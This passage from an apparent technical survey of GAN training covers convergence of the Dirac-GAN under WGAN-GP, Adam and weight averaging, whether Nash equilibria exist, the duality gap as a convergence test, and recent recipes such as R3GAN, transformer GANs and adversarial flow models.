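| Roth and colleagues' penalty | Yes | Yes |
| R1 | Yes | Yes |
| R2 | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means a counterexample exists, while a "yes" holds only under regularity conditions like those above. The negative results for the two Wasserstein methods also assume a fixed number of critic steps per generator step. Training might still converge if the critic stayed exactly optimal.

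The Wasserstein GAN fails on the Dirac-GAN because its limit on the critic's slope has no effect near the equilibrium, where the slope is well inside the allowed range. The updates there are those of the unregularized game with f(t) = t, which cycle or spiral outwards. The optimal critic's slope also jumps between −1 and 1 when θ changes sign, which gradient steps cannot follow.

The one-centred penalty in WGAN-GP pushes the magnitude of the critic's slope towards 1, but the equilibrium needs a slope of 0. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 1, every critic step close to the equilibrium changes the slope by about 0.1. The steps never shrink, so the updates cannot converge.

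WGAN-GP nevertheless works well on images, which surprised Mescheder and colleagues. They suggest two explanations. WGAN-GP may circle the equilibrium so closely that the images are still good, or richer discriminators may have stable solutions that the linear one lacks. For example, suppose the Dirac-GAN has the discriminator ψ₁x² + ψ₂x. If ψ₁ is positive, the score has a minimum at the data, and a generated point that moves away is pushed back. For f(t) = t, the eigenvalues are −ψ₁ ± √(ψ₁² − 1), the same as for R1 with γ = 2ψ₁. Training also increases ψ₁ whenever the generated point is away from 0, which makes the score steeper around the data. If ψ₁ becomes too large for the step size, the updates overshoot.

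Mescheder and colleagues call such points energy solutions and found them in small experiments with two-dimensional data. They trained six network designs on four datasets and kept the best settings for each method. Training with R1 or R2 ended slightly closer to the data than unregularized training or WGAN-GP. On circular data, the best discriminators trained with R1 and R2 were 0 around the data, while the best ones trained without regularization or with WGAN-GP had a valley there. The small gap between the methods suggests that lacking a guarantee often does little harm on easy problems.

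### Momentum and averaging

All the calculations so far use plain gradient steps, but most GANs train with Adam. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, derived equations for the continuous motion that Adam approximates when both players use it. Near an equilibrium, an eigenvalue λ of the plain game becomes

(λ − cλ²)/√ε, with c = h(1 + β)/(2√ε(1 − β))

Here β is the weight that Adam gives to past gradients, and ε is a small constant in its formula. For the Dirac-GAN with f(t) = t, λ is ±i and −λ² is 1, so the real part is c/√ε. This is positive for every β between −1 and 1, so the pair spirals outwards. Feng and colleagues proved that Adam's discrete updates also diverge on every game of this bilinear type, whatever the settings.

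In games with some damping, the added term in the same formula has the sign of b² − a², so it destabilizes any direction in which rotation is faster than damping. The fraction (1 + β)/(1 − β) is 19 at β = 0.9, 1 at β = 0 and 1/3 at β = −0.5, so less momentum allows convergence over a wider range of step sizes. In ordinary minimization, more momentum widens the range. The theory covers exact gradients, but Feng and colleagues' GAN experiments with random batches agreed with its predictions about momentum.

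Averaging the generator's weights over time is also standard. The averaged generator usually makes better images than the current one, and the Dirac-GAN may show why. If the average moves a tenth of the way towards the current generator per unit of time, it follows a circle about a tenth the size of the generator's. But the average never reaches the centre, and it does not affect training.

Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026), in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, let the average take part. Their generator has an extra loss that penalizes differences between its images and those of the averaged generator. On the Dirac-GAN with f(t) = t and equal learning rates, with m for the averaged parameter, this gives

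dθ/dt = −ψ − α(θ − m)

dψ/dt = θ

dm/dt = η(θ − m)

where α is the weight of the extra loss and η is the speed of the average. The three eigenvalues solve

λ³ + (α + η)λ² + λ + η = 0

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, all three eigenvalues have negative real parts if every coefficient is positive and α + η is greater than η. Any positive α therefore gives local convergence to the exact equilibrium. Without the extra loss, the eigenvalues are ±i and −η, and the generator keeps circling the equilibrium.

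Convergence can still be slow, because the generator cannot approach the equilibrium faster than the average it is tied to does. With α = 1, the slowest eigenvalue is −0.11 when η = 0.1 and about −0.001 when η = 0.001.

On photographs of faces, the extra loss improved ProjectedGAN's FID from 3.90 to 3.15. It slightly worsened the FID of StyleNAT, a generator built from transformer layers, from 2.17 to 2.27. These results are consistent with damping but do not show that damping caused them, because the loss also gives the generator a direct target for each image.

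Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, add friction to both players. They describe training by the parameters' positions and velocities, and prove that strong enough friction makes the velocities decay exponentially near an equilibrium. In their Dirac-GAN experiment, the ordinary updates kept cycling, while those with friction spiralled into the equilibrium.

The theorem does not fully explain that experiment, because parameters can stop moving without reaching the equilibrium. In the equations that Luo and colleagues analyse, friction can stop them anywhere. Suppose a Dirac-GAN with f(t) = t starts with the ordinary gradient as its initial velocity and has no optional coupling between the players. With friction λ, its parameters stop at λ/√(1 + λ²) of their starting distance from the equilibrium. The theorem requires λ above 2 here, so they would stop at no less than 89 percent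 of that distance.

### Exact dynamics in many dimensions

The eigenvalue test also applies to larger models whose training can be calculated exactly, such as Bond and Doğan's linear generator, which has to find a few hidden directions in noisy data. In n dimensions, the generator's alignment with those directions follows deterministic equations with an error of at most a constant divided by √n.

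These equations have a continuum of equilibria. If the discriminator's directions are unrelated to both the true and the generated ones, neither network changes, however well or badly the generator matches the data. Training can stop at such an equilibrium if a small amount of discriminator alignment shrinks to zero rather than grows.

Suppose the discriminator's learning rate is 0.5, the generator's is 0.1 and the noise has variance 1. Suppose also that one hidden direction has a signal strength of 1.8 in the data, while the generator uses 2.1. Under Bond and Doğan's conditions, every alignment between about 0.87 and 1 (a perfect match) is then stable, so training can end with a generator that is only partly aligned. If the generator uses a strength below 1.0, even the perfect match becomes unstable.

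When there are several directions, stability depends on their orientation as well as their strengths. Bond and Doğan took two directions with true strengths of 0.8 and 1.8 and assumed strengths of 0.5 and 2.1, and rotated the axes of the assumed strengths. The largest real part among the eigenvalues at the perfect match rose from −0.150 without rotation to 0.378 at 90 degrees. It crossed zero at about 34 degrees, so the mismatch in orientation made the correct solution unstable.

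Bond and Doğan found a second kind of partial alignment, in which the discriminator stays aligned with one of the generator's directions. With the learning rates and noise above, such an equilibrium exists if the assumed strength is more than 0.5 below the true one. They proved that it exists but did not determine whether it is stable, so training may or may not end there. Their stability results for the other equilibria are local, so they do not show which starting points lead to the perfect match.

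## Whether an equilibrium exists and gradient methods can find it

The local convergence theorems for GANs assume that the game has an equilibrium and that training gets close to it. Either assumption can fail when the networks have limited size, and some GANs make good images without settling at a Nash equilibrium.

### A game without a pure equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed move can be beaten, so the game has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random. A GAN trains one generator against one discriminator, so it needs a pure equilibrium, in which each player has one fixed strategy. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of small GANs that behave like rock-paper-scissors and therefore have no pure equilibrium.

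In one example game, the data lie on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each with probability 1/3. The generator always outputs a single angle θ. The discriminator chooses an angle φ and gives a point d radians from φ the score exp(−10d²), which is 1 at φ and almost 0 far away. The discriminator maximizes the average score of the data minus the score of the generated point, and the generator minimizes this difference.

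For any θ, some data point is at least 120 degrees away, so the discriminator can centre its score there and get a value of about 1/3. For any φ, the generator can move to θ = φ and push the value down to about 1/3 − 1 = −2/3 or lower. At an equilibrium neither player could improve, so the value would have to be at least about 1/3 and at most about −2/3, which is impossible.

Mixed strategies solve this. If the generator picks one of the three data angles at random, it reproduces the data and every discriminator gets 0. *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hsieh, Liu and Cevher) recasts essentially all existing GAN objectives as games over mixed strategies.

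The generator above was too weak to match the data. In a second example, the generator places three points, and the discriminator averages three such scores with separate centres. This game has a pure equilibrium, with the three points and the three centres all at the data angles. But suppose all three generated points start at 0 degrees and the players take turns giving their best response. The discriminator moves its centres close to 120 and 240 degrees, with at least two of them near the same angle. The generator then moves all its points to that angle, and the discriminator moves its centres away again. Arora and colleagues proved that the generated points stay together forever and jump to a different data angle each time.

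### Approximate equilibria

Arora and colleagues also proved that a weaker kind of equilibrium, called an ε-approximate equilibrium, exists for large enough generators. A generator and discriminator form such an equilibrium with value v if no other discriminator can raise the objective above v + ε and no other generator can lower it below v − ε.

Their theorem concerns a mixture of T generators, each with p weights, against a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere. This is an ε-approximate equilibrium if T is proportional to p/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. The conditions are:

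- A single generator can put nearly all its samples at any chosen point.
- The outputs of both networks change at a bounded rate as their weights or inputs change.
- The objective replaces the logarithm with a concave function that is bounded and has a bounded slope. A slightly modified logarithm qualifies, as does the Wasserstein objective, but the plain logarithm does not.

An infinite mixture of generators could copy the data by putting one generator at each data point. A discriminator with p weights can represent only a limited range of functions, so T generators sampled at random from the infinite mixture fool the discriminator almost as well as the full mixture does.

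The mixture can also be built as a single network with one more layer. An extra random input selects one of the T generators, and large negative inputs switch off the rest. The result is an approximate pure equilibrium for a generator with about p² weights. Image GANs have no such selector, and Arora and colleagues left open whether pure equilibria exist for the architectures in use. They also pointed out that training might not find an equilibrium even if one exists.

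"Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets" shows that finite mixtures of generators and discriminators can have an approximate equilibrium, and it tests a practical version by training five of each together. On CIFAR-10, this raised DCGAN's Inception score from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single DCGAN with five times as many weights reached 7.34. The gain fits the theory, but the experiment did not test whether the single GAN lacked an equilibrium.

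### Training that only looks successful

An approximate equilibrium does not guarantee that the generator has learned the data distribution. By the same counting argument, a discriminator with p weights cannot distinguish the data from a fixed list of about p/ε² samples (again up to a logarithmic factor) by more than ε. A generator that only reproduces such a list can therefore reach an approximate equilibrium. More training data for the discriminator would not help, because its size limits it.

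Arora and colleagues measured how far a generator that memorizes its training set can be from the data. In their example, the data is Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each coordinate, so samples have a length of about 1. The JSD between the generator and the data is log 2, its maximum, and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1 unless the training set is exponentially large in d. A generator that always outputs the mean would be closer, at a Wasserstein distance of about 1.

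The theorem's guarantee applies only to generators that draw from a very long list of images. For a discriminator with ten million weights and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is a billion samples, so the theorem does not show that a generator with only a few thousand different images would fool it. Its point is that a discriminator output of 1/2 is weak evidence that the generated distribution matches the real one.

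### Generators that cannot match the data

Farnia and Ozdaglar consider the equilibrium at the global optimum of little practical interest, because a generator that reproduces the training samples exactly has only memorized them. Common forms of regularization also prevent the generator from reproducing them exactly. Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore study generators that cannot match the data.

"GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria" (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves its main theorem for Gaussian data with mean 0 and standard deviation σ above 1 in every direction. The generator is linear, Wz + u, and the matrix W is limited so that it cannot stretch the standard Gaussian noise z in any direction. In this setting, the original GAN has no Nash equilibrium if the discriminator is unrestricted and the noise has as many dimensions as the data. The Wasserstein GAN has none in one dimension.

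In the one-dimensional Wasserstein case, suppose σ = 2 and the generator is wz + u with w between −1 and 1. The generator closest to the data has w = 1 and u = 0, and its Wasserstein distance from the data is 0.80. Since the data are more spread out than the samples, the optimal critic is |x|. This critic rises away from the centre on both sides, so the generator can raise its score by shifting all its samples to one side.

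| Shift u | Objective against the fixed critic | True Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.17 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 2.02 |

The generator closest to the data and its optimal critic are not even a local Nash equilibrium, because with the critic held fixed, even a tiny shift of the generator's samples away from the data lowers its loss. No other pair can be a Nash equilibrium, because any equilibrium must include the generator closest to the data.

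A GAN can have an equilibrium even when its generator cannot match the data. If the data are narrower than the noise and the generator cannot shrink the noise, the optimal critic is −|x|, which keeps the samples centred. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that the best generator and its critic form a Nash equilibrium in this case.

### Trained GANs at points that are not Nash equilibria

To test real networks, Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST and CelebA for 200,000 generator steps each: a Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping, a WGAN-GP, and a GAN with spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps.

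At a local Nash equilibrium, small changes to the generator could not have lowered its loss. In all six runs, the loss fell rapidly from the start, and the images lost their quality completely. The falling loss is more important evidence than the degraded images, because a generator at the global optimum could also drift away from the data, but its loss would not fall.

This test does not distinguish a GAN that has settled at a point other than a Nash equilibrium from one that is still moving. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, examined the trained weights more directly. They trained GANs with the non-saturating loss and with WGAN-GP on a mixture of two Gaussians, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and made three measurements at the best weights:

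- The gradients of both networks were small, so training was close to a stationary point.
- In most cases, the eigenvalues of the game's Jacobian showed that the point was stable. Large imaginary parts showed that the weights also rotate around it, as in the Dirac-GAN.
- The curvature of the generator's own loss was negative in some directions, so the generator was at a saddle point and not at a minimum.

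The generator could therefore have lowered its loss if the discriminator had stayed still. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle that rotates fast enough to keep the ball from rolling off. When the generator starts to move downhill, the discriminator's response turns that direction uphill. They found a saddle point in every case they examined, although the GANs did well on the usual quality measures. This led them to question whether a good generator needs a Nash equilibrium.

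### An equilibrium in which the generator moves first

A Nash equilibrium ignores the order of play, but in the GAN objective the generator moves first and the discriminator responds. Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed an equilibrium that allows for a limited response. They replace V(G, D) with

V_prox(G, D) = maximum over D′ of V(G, D′) − (λ/2) · ‖D′ − D‖²

Here D′ is the discriminator's response, and the last term penalizes moving far from D. The size of the change from D to D′ is the root mean square of its gradient on the real data. A proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game. As λ goes to infinity, the discriminator cannot respond, and a proximal equilibrium becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0, the discriminator can respond freely, and the generator only has to be best against an optimal discriminator.

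For Wasserstein GANs, they proved that the generator closest to the data is part of a proximal equilibrium under certain conditions. With the ordinary distance, one condition is that every data point lies at least some fixed positive distance from its generated match. The one-dimensional example above does not meet this condition, because the data point at 0 is matched with the generated point at 0.

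They then repeated the freezing test with λ = 0.1, letting the discriminator take 50 steps in response to each generator update. With spectral normalization, the objective now changed little and the images kept their quality. This suggests that the trained pairs were close to a proximal equilibrium, though not at a Nash equilibrium.

Training on V_prox from the start raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10 for two sizes of spectrally normalized GAN, from 5.12 to 5.72 for one and from 5.62 to 6.12 for the other. But it used 20 discriminator steps per generator step, compared with 5 in ordinary training, which may explain part of the gain.

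### Bad basins and paired losses

Even if a game has a good equilibrium, training may get stuck before reaching it. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) studies n distinct real points and n generated points that can move freely, with an optimal discriminator for every arrangement. The 2014 convexity argument does not apply because it covers changes to probabilities at fixed locations, and here the generated points move.

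"Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs" (Sun et al., 2020) proves a result about separable losses, which score real and generated samples in separate terms, as the original GAN loss does. If every generated point sits on a real point but at least two share the same one, the arrangement is a strict local minimum. With n real and n generated points, there are nⁿ − n! such arrangements, all forms of mode collapse. That is 2 for two points, 21 for three and almost 10 billion for ten.

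A paired loss instead applies the logarithm to the difference between the raw scores of one real and one generated sample. Sun and colleagues proved that from any arrangement of the generated samples, there is a continuous path to the global minimum along which this loss never rises.

The table shows both losses for two points, scaled so that the global minimum is −0.693. The first two columns of values follow their calculation, which pairs each generated point with a fixed real point. The last column applies the same method to randomly drawn pairs, so the loss averages over all pairs.

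| Position of the generated points | Separable | Paired, fixed partners | Paired, random partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on each real point | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.477 | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| One on its partner, the other on neither | −0.347 | −0.347 | −0.173 |
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To escape mode collapse, one generated point has to leave the shared real point and move to the other real point. The separable loss rises from −0.477 to −0.347 when the point leaves. With fixed partners, the loss stays at −0.347 until the point arrives, then drops to −0.693.

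With random partners, the basin returns because leaving it raises the loss again. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* adopts the paired loss and cites this theorem as a reason, but it defines the loss as an average over real and generated samples without fixed partners, so the theorem does not carry over directly.

Even with fixed partners, gradient descent may not follow the good path, because, as Sun and colleagues note, an algorithm may be unable to follow a path even if the loss does not rise along it. In the two-point case, the path is flat until the end, so an optimal discriminator gives the generator no gradient along it. Their extension to networks also requires both networks to be powerful enough.

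One experiment used real networks and 100 data points in two clusters, at 0 and 4. With the separable loss, the generator collapsed onto the cluster at 0. The discriminator's loss came close to 0.48, and its output was about 1/3 at 0 and 1 at 4, which is optimal for that collapsed state. The generator eventually escaped, so the basins slowed training in this case but did not stop it. With the paired loss, it escaped after about 800 steps, roughly three times faster than with the separable loss. Wider networks escaped faster with both losses.

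### How hard local equilibria are to find

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a smooth function has an approximate min-max point. Approximate local min-max points always exist if the required precision is not too high, but finding one is PPAD-complete. That makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. The paper also proved that any method that uses only the function's values and gradients needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case.

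The PPAD result assumed joint constraints, where one player's choice limits what the other may do. GANs have no such constraints. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) removed this assumption and proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player's variables range between 0 and 1. The problem is only to find a point where neither player can gain much to first order, meaning by following its own gradient. A later result from 2026 extended the hardness to quadratic functions.

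A point comparable to an equilibrium is much easier to find in ordinary minimization, because each gradient step lowers one function, which limits the number of steps. A two-player game has no single function that every step lowers, which is consistent with the cycling seen in GANs.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem implies that no efficient method works for every smooth game unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently. They present it as a fundamental reason why GANs are hard to train, but it does not establish this for GANs in particular, because their hard functions encode logical circuits and do not come from a generator and a discriminator. Berard and colleagues found saddle points with small gradients, so some GANs do get close to the kind of point that is hard to find in the worst case.

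### A topological barrier

Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, proved in November 2026 that some games defeat a broad class of methods, regardless of computing power. Their example has two players who each choose three numbers between 0 and 1. The first player maximizes, and the second minimizes,

q(x) + ½‖x − y‖², with q(z) = z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₂

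The second player does best by copying the first, so y = x at every equilibrium, where the gradient of the squared term is zero. Equilibria can therefore occur only at points of the cube where each component of the gradient of q is zero or points out of the cube. These points are the centre of the cube and a closed loop of six of its edges. On the edge (t, 0, 0), for example, the gradient is (0, t − 1, −t), so the first player could gain only by moving out of the cube.

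The theorem shows that no continuous, deterministic update rule that leaves every equilibrium fixed can make the whole set of equilibria a stable attractor for all starting points. If such a rule existed, then after enough steps it would move every point of a sheet stretched across the loop inside the cube close to the loop or the centre, while the sheet's rim stayed fixed. This would tear the sheet, which a continuous map cannot do.

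The result covers projected gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and momentum methods, and it allows step sizes to change. It also holds for small changes to the game and for approximate equilibria. Soleymani and colleagues state that it does not cover methods that are random or discontinuous, that aim for one particular equilibrium, or that move along the set.

A method can fail this test and still find an equilibrium. The same barrier applies to maximizing q alone over the cube, even though small projected gradient steps always end at a stationary point in that problem. These steps fail the test because a start very close to the centre can move away from it and end on the loop.

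The theorem suggests limits on what general convergence proofs can establish for GANs, but it does not explain any observed failure. GAN training uses random batches, so its updates are not deterministic. The loop also depends on the walls of the cube, whereas most GANs have no limits on their weights. Weight clipping confines the critic's weights to a box but leaves the generator's weights free. Nobody has shown that the equilibria of a real GAN form such a loop.

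### The duality gap as a test of convergence

The loss of either network reveals little about convergence, because it depends on the other network. The duality gap instead measures how much the two could gain by deviating:

gap(θ, φ) = maximum over φ′ of V(θ, φ′) − minimum over θ′ of V(θ′, φ)

The duality gap of a generator G and discriminator D is max_D′ V(G, D′) − min_G′ V(G′, D), where V is the original GAN objective. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. If the discriminator is unrestricted, the first term is 2·JSD − 2 log 2, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data and generator distributions. If some generator can match the data, the second term, min_G′ V(G′, D), is at most −2 log 2. The gap is then at least 2·JSD, so a small gap means that the generator's distribution is close to the data distribution.

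In the earlier three-outcome case, the generator's initial distribution and its optimal discriminator have a gap of −1.136 + 1.946 = 0.81. If the generator then matches the data but the discriminator stays the same, the gap is still 0.56. The gap can therefore be large even when the generator matches the data, if the discriminator has not been updated.

Computing the duality gap exactly is NP-hard, as Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*. The usual way to estimate it is to copy both networks, train each copy for a fixed number of steps against the other network's original, and take the difference between the two results. Farnia and Ozdaglar's freezing test is the generator's half of this procedure.

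The estimate can be close to zero at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, so training the copy does not change or improve it. Sidheekh and colleagues add a small random change to each copy's weights before training it, which usually lets it move away from the saddle point. On mixtures of Gaussians, both the original and perturbed estimates approached zero when training converged. They report that the perturbed estimate was better at detecting mode collapse and divergence.

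The gap alone is not enough to judge whether the generator is good. At the stable saddle points that Berard and colleagues found, an accurate gap would be positive even though the images were good. In practice, estimating the gap involves searching only over networks of a fixed size, so the estimate can be close to zero for a generator that has memorized enough samples.

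## How current GAN training handles these failures

After 2017, GAN designs accumulated many tricks against instability and mode collapse. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a better loss makes most of these tricks unnecessary. Its design, R3GAN, combines the paired loss with the R1 and R2 gradient penalties. Several later recipes start from the same combination but still have to deal with vanishing gradients and cycling.

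### The paired loss in practice

Let s be the discriminator's raw score, which is higher for samples that look real. For a random pair of a real sample x and a generated sample G(z), let d = s(x) − s(G(z)). The discriminator minimizes the average of log(1 + e^(−d)). Huang and colleagues write this as a minimax game, in which the generator maximizes the same quantity. In other recent systems, the generator instead minimizes the average of log(1 + e^d).

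These two versions differ in the same way as the original and non-saturating losses. If a real sample scores d = 5 higher than a generated one, the minimax version multiplies the gradient of the generated sample's score by 0.007, and the version with a separate generator loss multiplies it by 0.993.

Under the classic loss, a generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past a single boundary between real and generated data. Huang and colleagues argue that the paired loss prevents this because it keeps a boundary near every real sample. The landscape theorem they cite assumes fixed pairs of real and generated samples, so the evidence that the paired loss improves mode coverage comes from experiments.

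The paired loss does not stop the cycling. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator always gives the real sample a score of 0, so the paired objective differs from the classic one only by a constant, and training follows the same circles. Huang and colleagues proved that adding R1 or R2 to the paired loss makes training converge locally, under nearly the same conditions that Mescheder and colleagues used for classic GANs.

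### The StackedMNIST test

Huang and colleagues tested the loss on StackedMNIST, the dataset Metz and colleagues had used, in which each image contains three digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. The generator and discriminator were small residual networks without normalization layers. A pretrained digit classifier identified which combinations the generator produced. The last column is the KL divergence between the distribution of generated combinations and a uniform distribution over all 1,000.

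| Loss | Combinations produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Classic, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired, R1 only | Diverged | – |
| Classic, R1 only | Diverged | – |

The penalties determined whether training was stable, while the number of modes the generator covered depended on the paired loss. A generator that spread its samples evenly over 693 combinations would have a KL divergence of only 0.37, so the generator trained with the classic loss also sampled the 693 it covered very unevenly.

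Changing the penalty weight γ from 0.1 to 100 did not stabilize the paired loss with R1 alone. In every run that diverged, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded.

### Why R1 alone can fail

The local convergence theorem requires only one of the two penalties, but Huang and colleagues point out that early training is highly unlikely to be close enough to the equilibrium for the theorem to apply. R1 flattens the discriminator around real samples, so if the generated samples are far away, a powerful discriminator can still be very steep around them.

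This problem can appear with a curved discriminator but not in the Dirac-GAN, where the two penalties are identical. With one real sample at 0, one generated sample at 1, and the score s(x) = −a·x³, the slope at 0 is zero for every a, so R1 is always zero. The discriminator's loss keeps falling as a grows, so R1 does not limit the slope at the generated sample, which has size 3a. With R2 and γ = 1, the best value of a is about 0.054, and the size of that slope is only 0.16. The classic and paired losses give the same result here, which is consistent with R1 alone failing under both.

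With both penalties, the average squared gradients on real and generated samples were roughly equal even early in training. The penalties act approximately like added noise, so using both smooths the real and the generated distribution.

### From StyleGAN2 to R3GAN

Huang and colleagues then rebuilt StyleGAN2, a widely used image GAN, in stages. They trained each version on FFHQ, a dataset of face photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels until the discriminator had processed 5 million real images. All versions had roughly the same number of weights.

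| Version | Change from the previous version | FID |
|---|---|---|
| A | StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| B | Removes ten StyleGAN2 features | 12.46 |
| C | Adds the paired loss with R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| D | Adds modern residual blocks | 9.95 |
| E | Adds grouped convolutions and inverted bottlenecks | 7.05 |

The removed features include the network that turns noise into style settings, the random noise inside the generator, and a statistic that helps the discriminator detect a lack of variety. With longer training and tuned settings, version E reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Version E's recall, which estimates how much of the real data's variety the generator covers, was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2.

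On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.09 in a single step. EDM, a strong diffusion model, needed 79 steps to reach 2.23.

### Are GANs still hard to train?

These results support a limited form of the claim that GANs need not be hard to train. A simple network with a stable loss can match designs that depend on many special features. However, the new loss accounts for only 0.81 points of the 5.41-point improvement in FID between versions B and E. Huang and colleagues credit the loss with making the architectural changes possible, but the sequence includes no run of the final architecture with the old loss.

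Version B trained stably on faces with R1 and no R2, as the StyleGAN models had done for years. The divergence on StackedMNIST therefore depends on the network and the data as well as on the penalty.

R3GAN still needs careful settings. Its final γ is 15 for faces at 256 by 256 pixels, 0.2 for the same faces at 64 by 64, and 0.005 for CIFAR-10. The training code keeps a copy of the generator with averaged weights and augments the discriminator's inputs. Most runs start with a burn-in phase, during which γ falls to a tenth of its initial value while the learning rate, the optimizer's averaging, the speed of weight averaging and the amount of augmentation also change. Huang and colleagues avoid momentum and normalization layers, and report that using either often makes training fail.

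Other researchers had less success with relativistic losses. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) reports that relativistic GANs with a DCGAN architecture were generally less stable than Wasserstein GANs. On MNIST their average FID was 101.8 with a standard deviation of 184.3, so results varied widely between runs. A light gradient regularizer improved the FID on CIFAR-10 from 21.0 to 19.6 but did not help on MNIST. These results are consistent with the proof by Huang and colleagues that the paired loss can fail to converge without a penalty, and they show that the loss is not a safe replacement by itself.

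*When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) adapts R3GAN's paired loss and both penalties to filling in missing values in time series, where the generator also minimizes its error on the missing values. R3GAN's success on images did not carry over to this task.

### Scaling GANs with transformers

R3GAN is a convolutional network, and Huang and colleagues did not test it on large images or on text-to-image generation. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) built GANs from transformers, the architecture behind most large generative models. Their model, GAT, generates compressed images that a pretrained decoder turns into pixels. They trained it with the paired loss and approximate versions of R1 and R2.

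The exact penalties are expensive because training has to differentiate a gradient. The approximation compares the score of a sample with its score after adding a little Gaussian noise:

R1 ≈ (γ/2) · average of (s(x) − s(x + σn))² / σ²

Here n is standard Gaussian noise. The score is nearly linear close to x, so the average squared difference is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. The estimate from a single noise draw is therefore right on average, but its standard deviation is about 1.4 times that average.

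Hyun and colleagues found that the generator's early layers did little in both small and large models. When they removed early blocks one at a time, the images hardly changed. They fixed this by having the earlier layers produce images too. The discriminator compares these images with real ones, with noise added to both. The noise is strongest for the earliest layers.

The other problem was that larger models often diverged when all sizes used the same learning rate, because wider networks change their outputs more at each step. Hyun and colleagues made the learning rate inversely proportional to the number of channels, so a model twice as wide gets half the rate. The second-smallest model diverged when they trained it at the smallest model's rate, and the smallest model converged slowly at the second-smallest model's rate.

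With these changes, the largest GAT reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels after 60 epochs. MeanFlow, a one-step generator from the diffusion family, had reached 3.43 after 240 epochs. Enlarging the discriminator helped more than enlarging the generator, so a strong discriminator is not necessarily a problem if gradient penalties limit its slope. Training the discriminator to also match the features of a pretrained vision network improved results substantially, so adversarial training alone does not account for the FID.

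*Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) found that when a generator produces images at several scales, each intermediate image can look real even though the sequence does not develop coherently into the final one. The method adds a loss that aligns the generator's outputs across scales.

### Adversarial flow models

When Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an unmodified transformer with adversarial losses in *Adversarial Flow Models*, training diverged. They attribute this to the GAN objective, which specifies the distribution of generated images but not which image each noise input should produce. Infinitely many assignments of noise to images are equally good, so the generator can keep drifting between them. Neither the paired loss nor the penalties address this problem.

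One remedy is to add a transport loss, the average squared distance between G(z) and z. Only one way of turning the noise into the data minimizes this distance, and the added loss pushes the generator towards it. The noise must have as many dimensions as the data for the distance to be defined.

The discriminator's training has three other parts:

- It uses the paired loss, and the generator uses the mirrored version with its own gradient.
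- It uses the approximate R1 and R2 penalties with noise of standard deviation 0.01. Computing them on only a quarter of each batch did not reduce quality.
- It adds a small logit-centring penalty, 0.01 times the average of (s(x) + s(G(z)))².

The centring penalty stops the scores from drifting up or down together. Nothing else in the objective does this, because adding the same number to every score leaves every difference d in the paired loss unchanged.

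Lin and colleagues tested the transport loss on ImageNet with a small model. The table gives the FID after 20 epochs, averaged over two runs with the same gradient penalty weight.

| Initial weight of the transport loss | FID |
|---|---|
| 0 | 174.9 |
| 0.1 | 54.9 |
| 0.2 | 53.9 |
| 0.5 | 157.1 |

Training without the transport loss diverged at every penalty weight tested. But a large weight on the transport loss hurts, because the loss also pulls the generator towards returning its input unchanged, so the weight has to shrink during training. After 100 epochs, a constant weight of 0.2 gave an FID of 29.4, while lowering it gradually to 0.01 gave 8.5.

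The largest standard adversarial flow model reached an FID of 2.38 in one step at 256 by 256 pixels. Reusing its layers to deepen the generator lowered the FID to 2.08 at 56 layers and 1.94 at 112. GAT's FID of 2.18 is better than the standard model's, but adversarial flow models do not use a pretrained vision network in the discriminator.

Lin and colleagues report that their generator still oscillates, so they keep an average of its weights. Once the average stops improving, they copy it back into the generator after every epoch. They also tried separate learning rates for the two networks and an optimizer designed for games, but neither helped.

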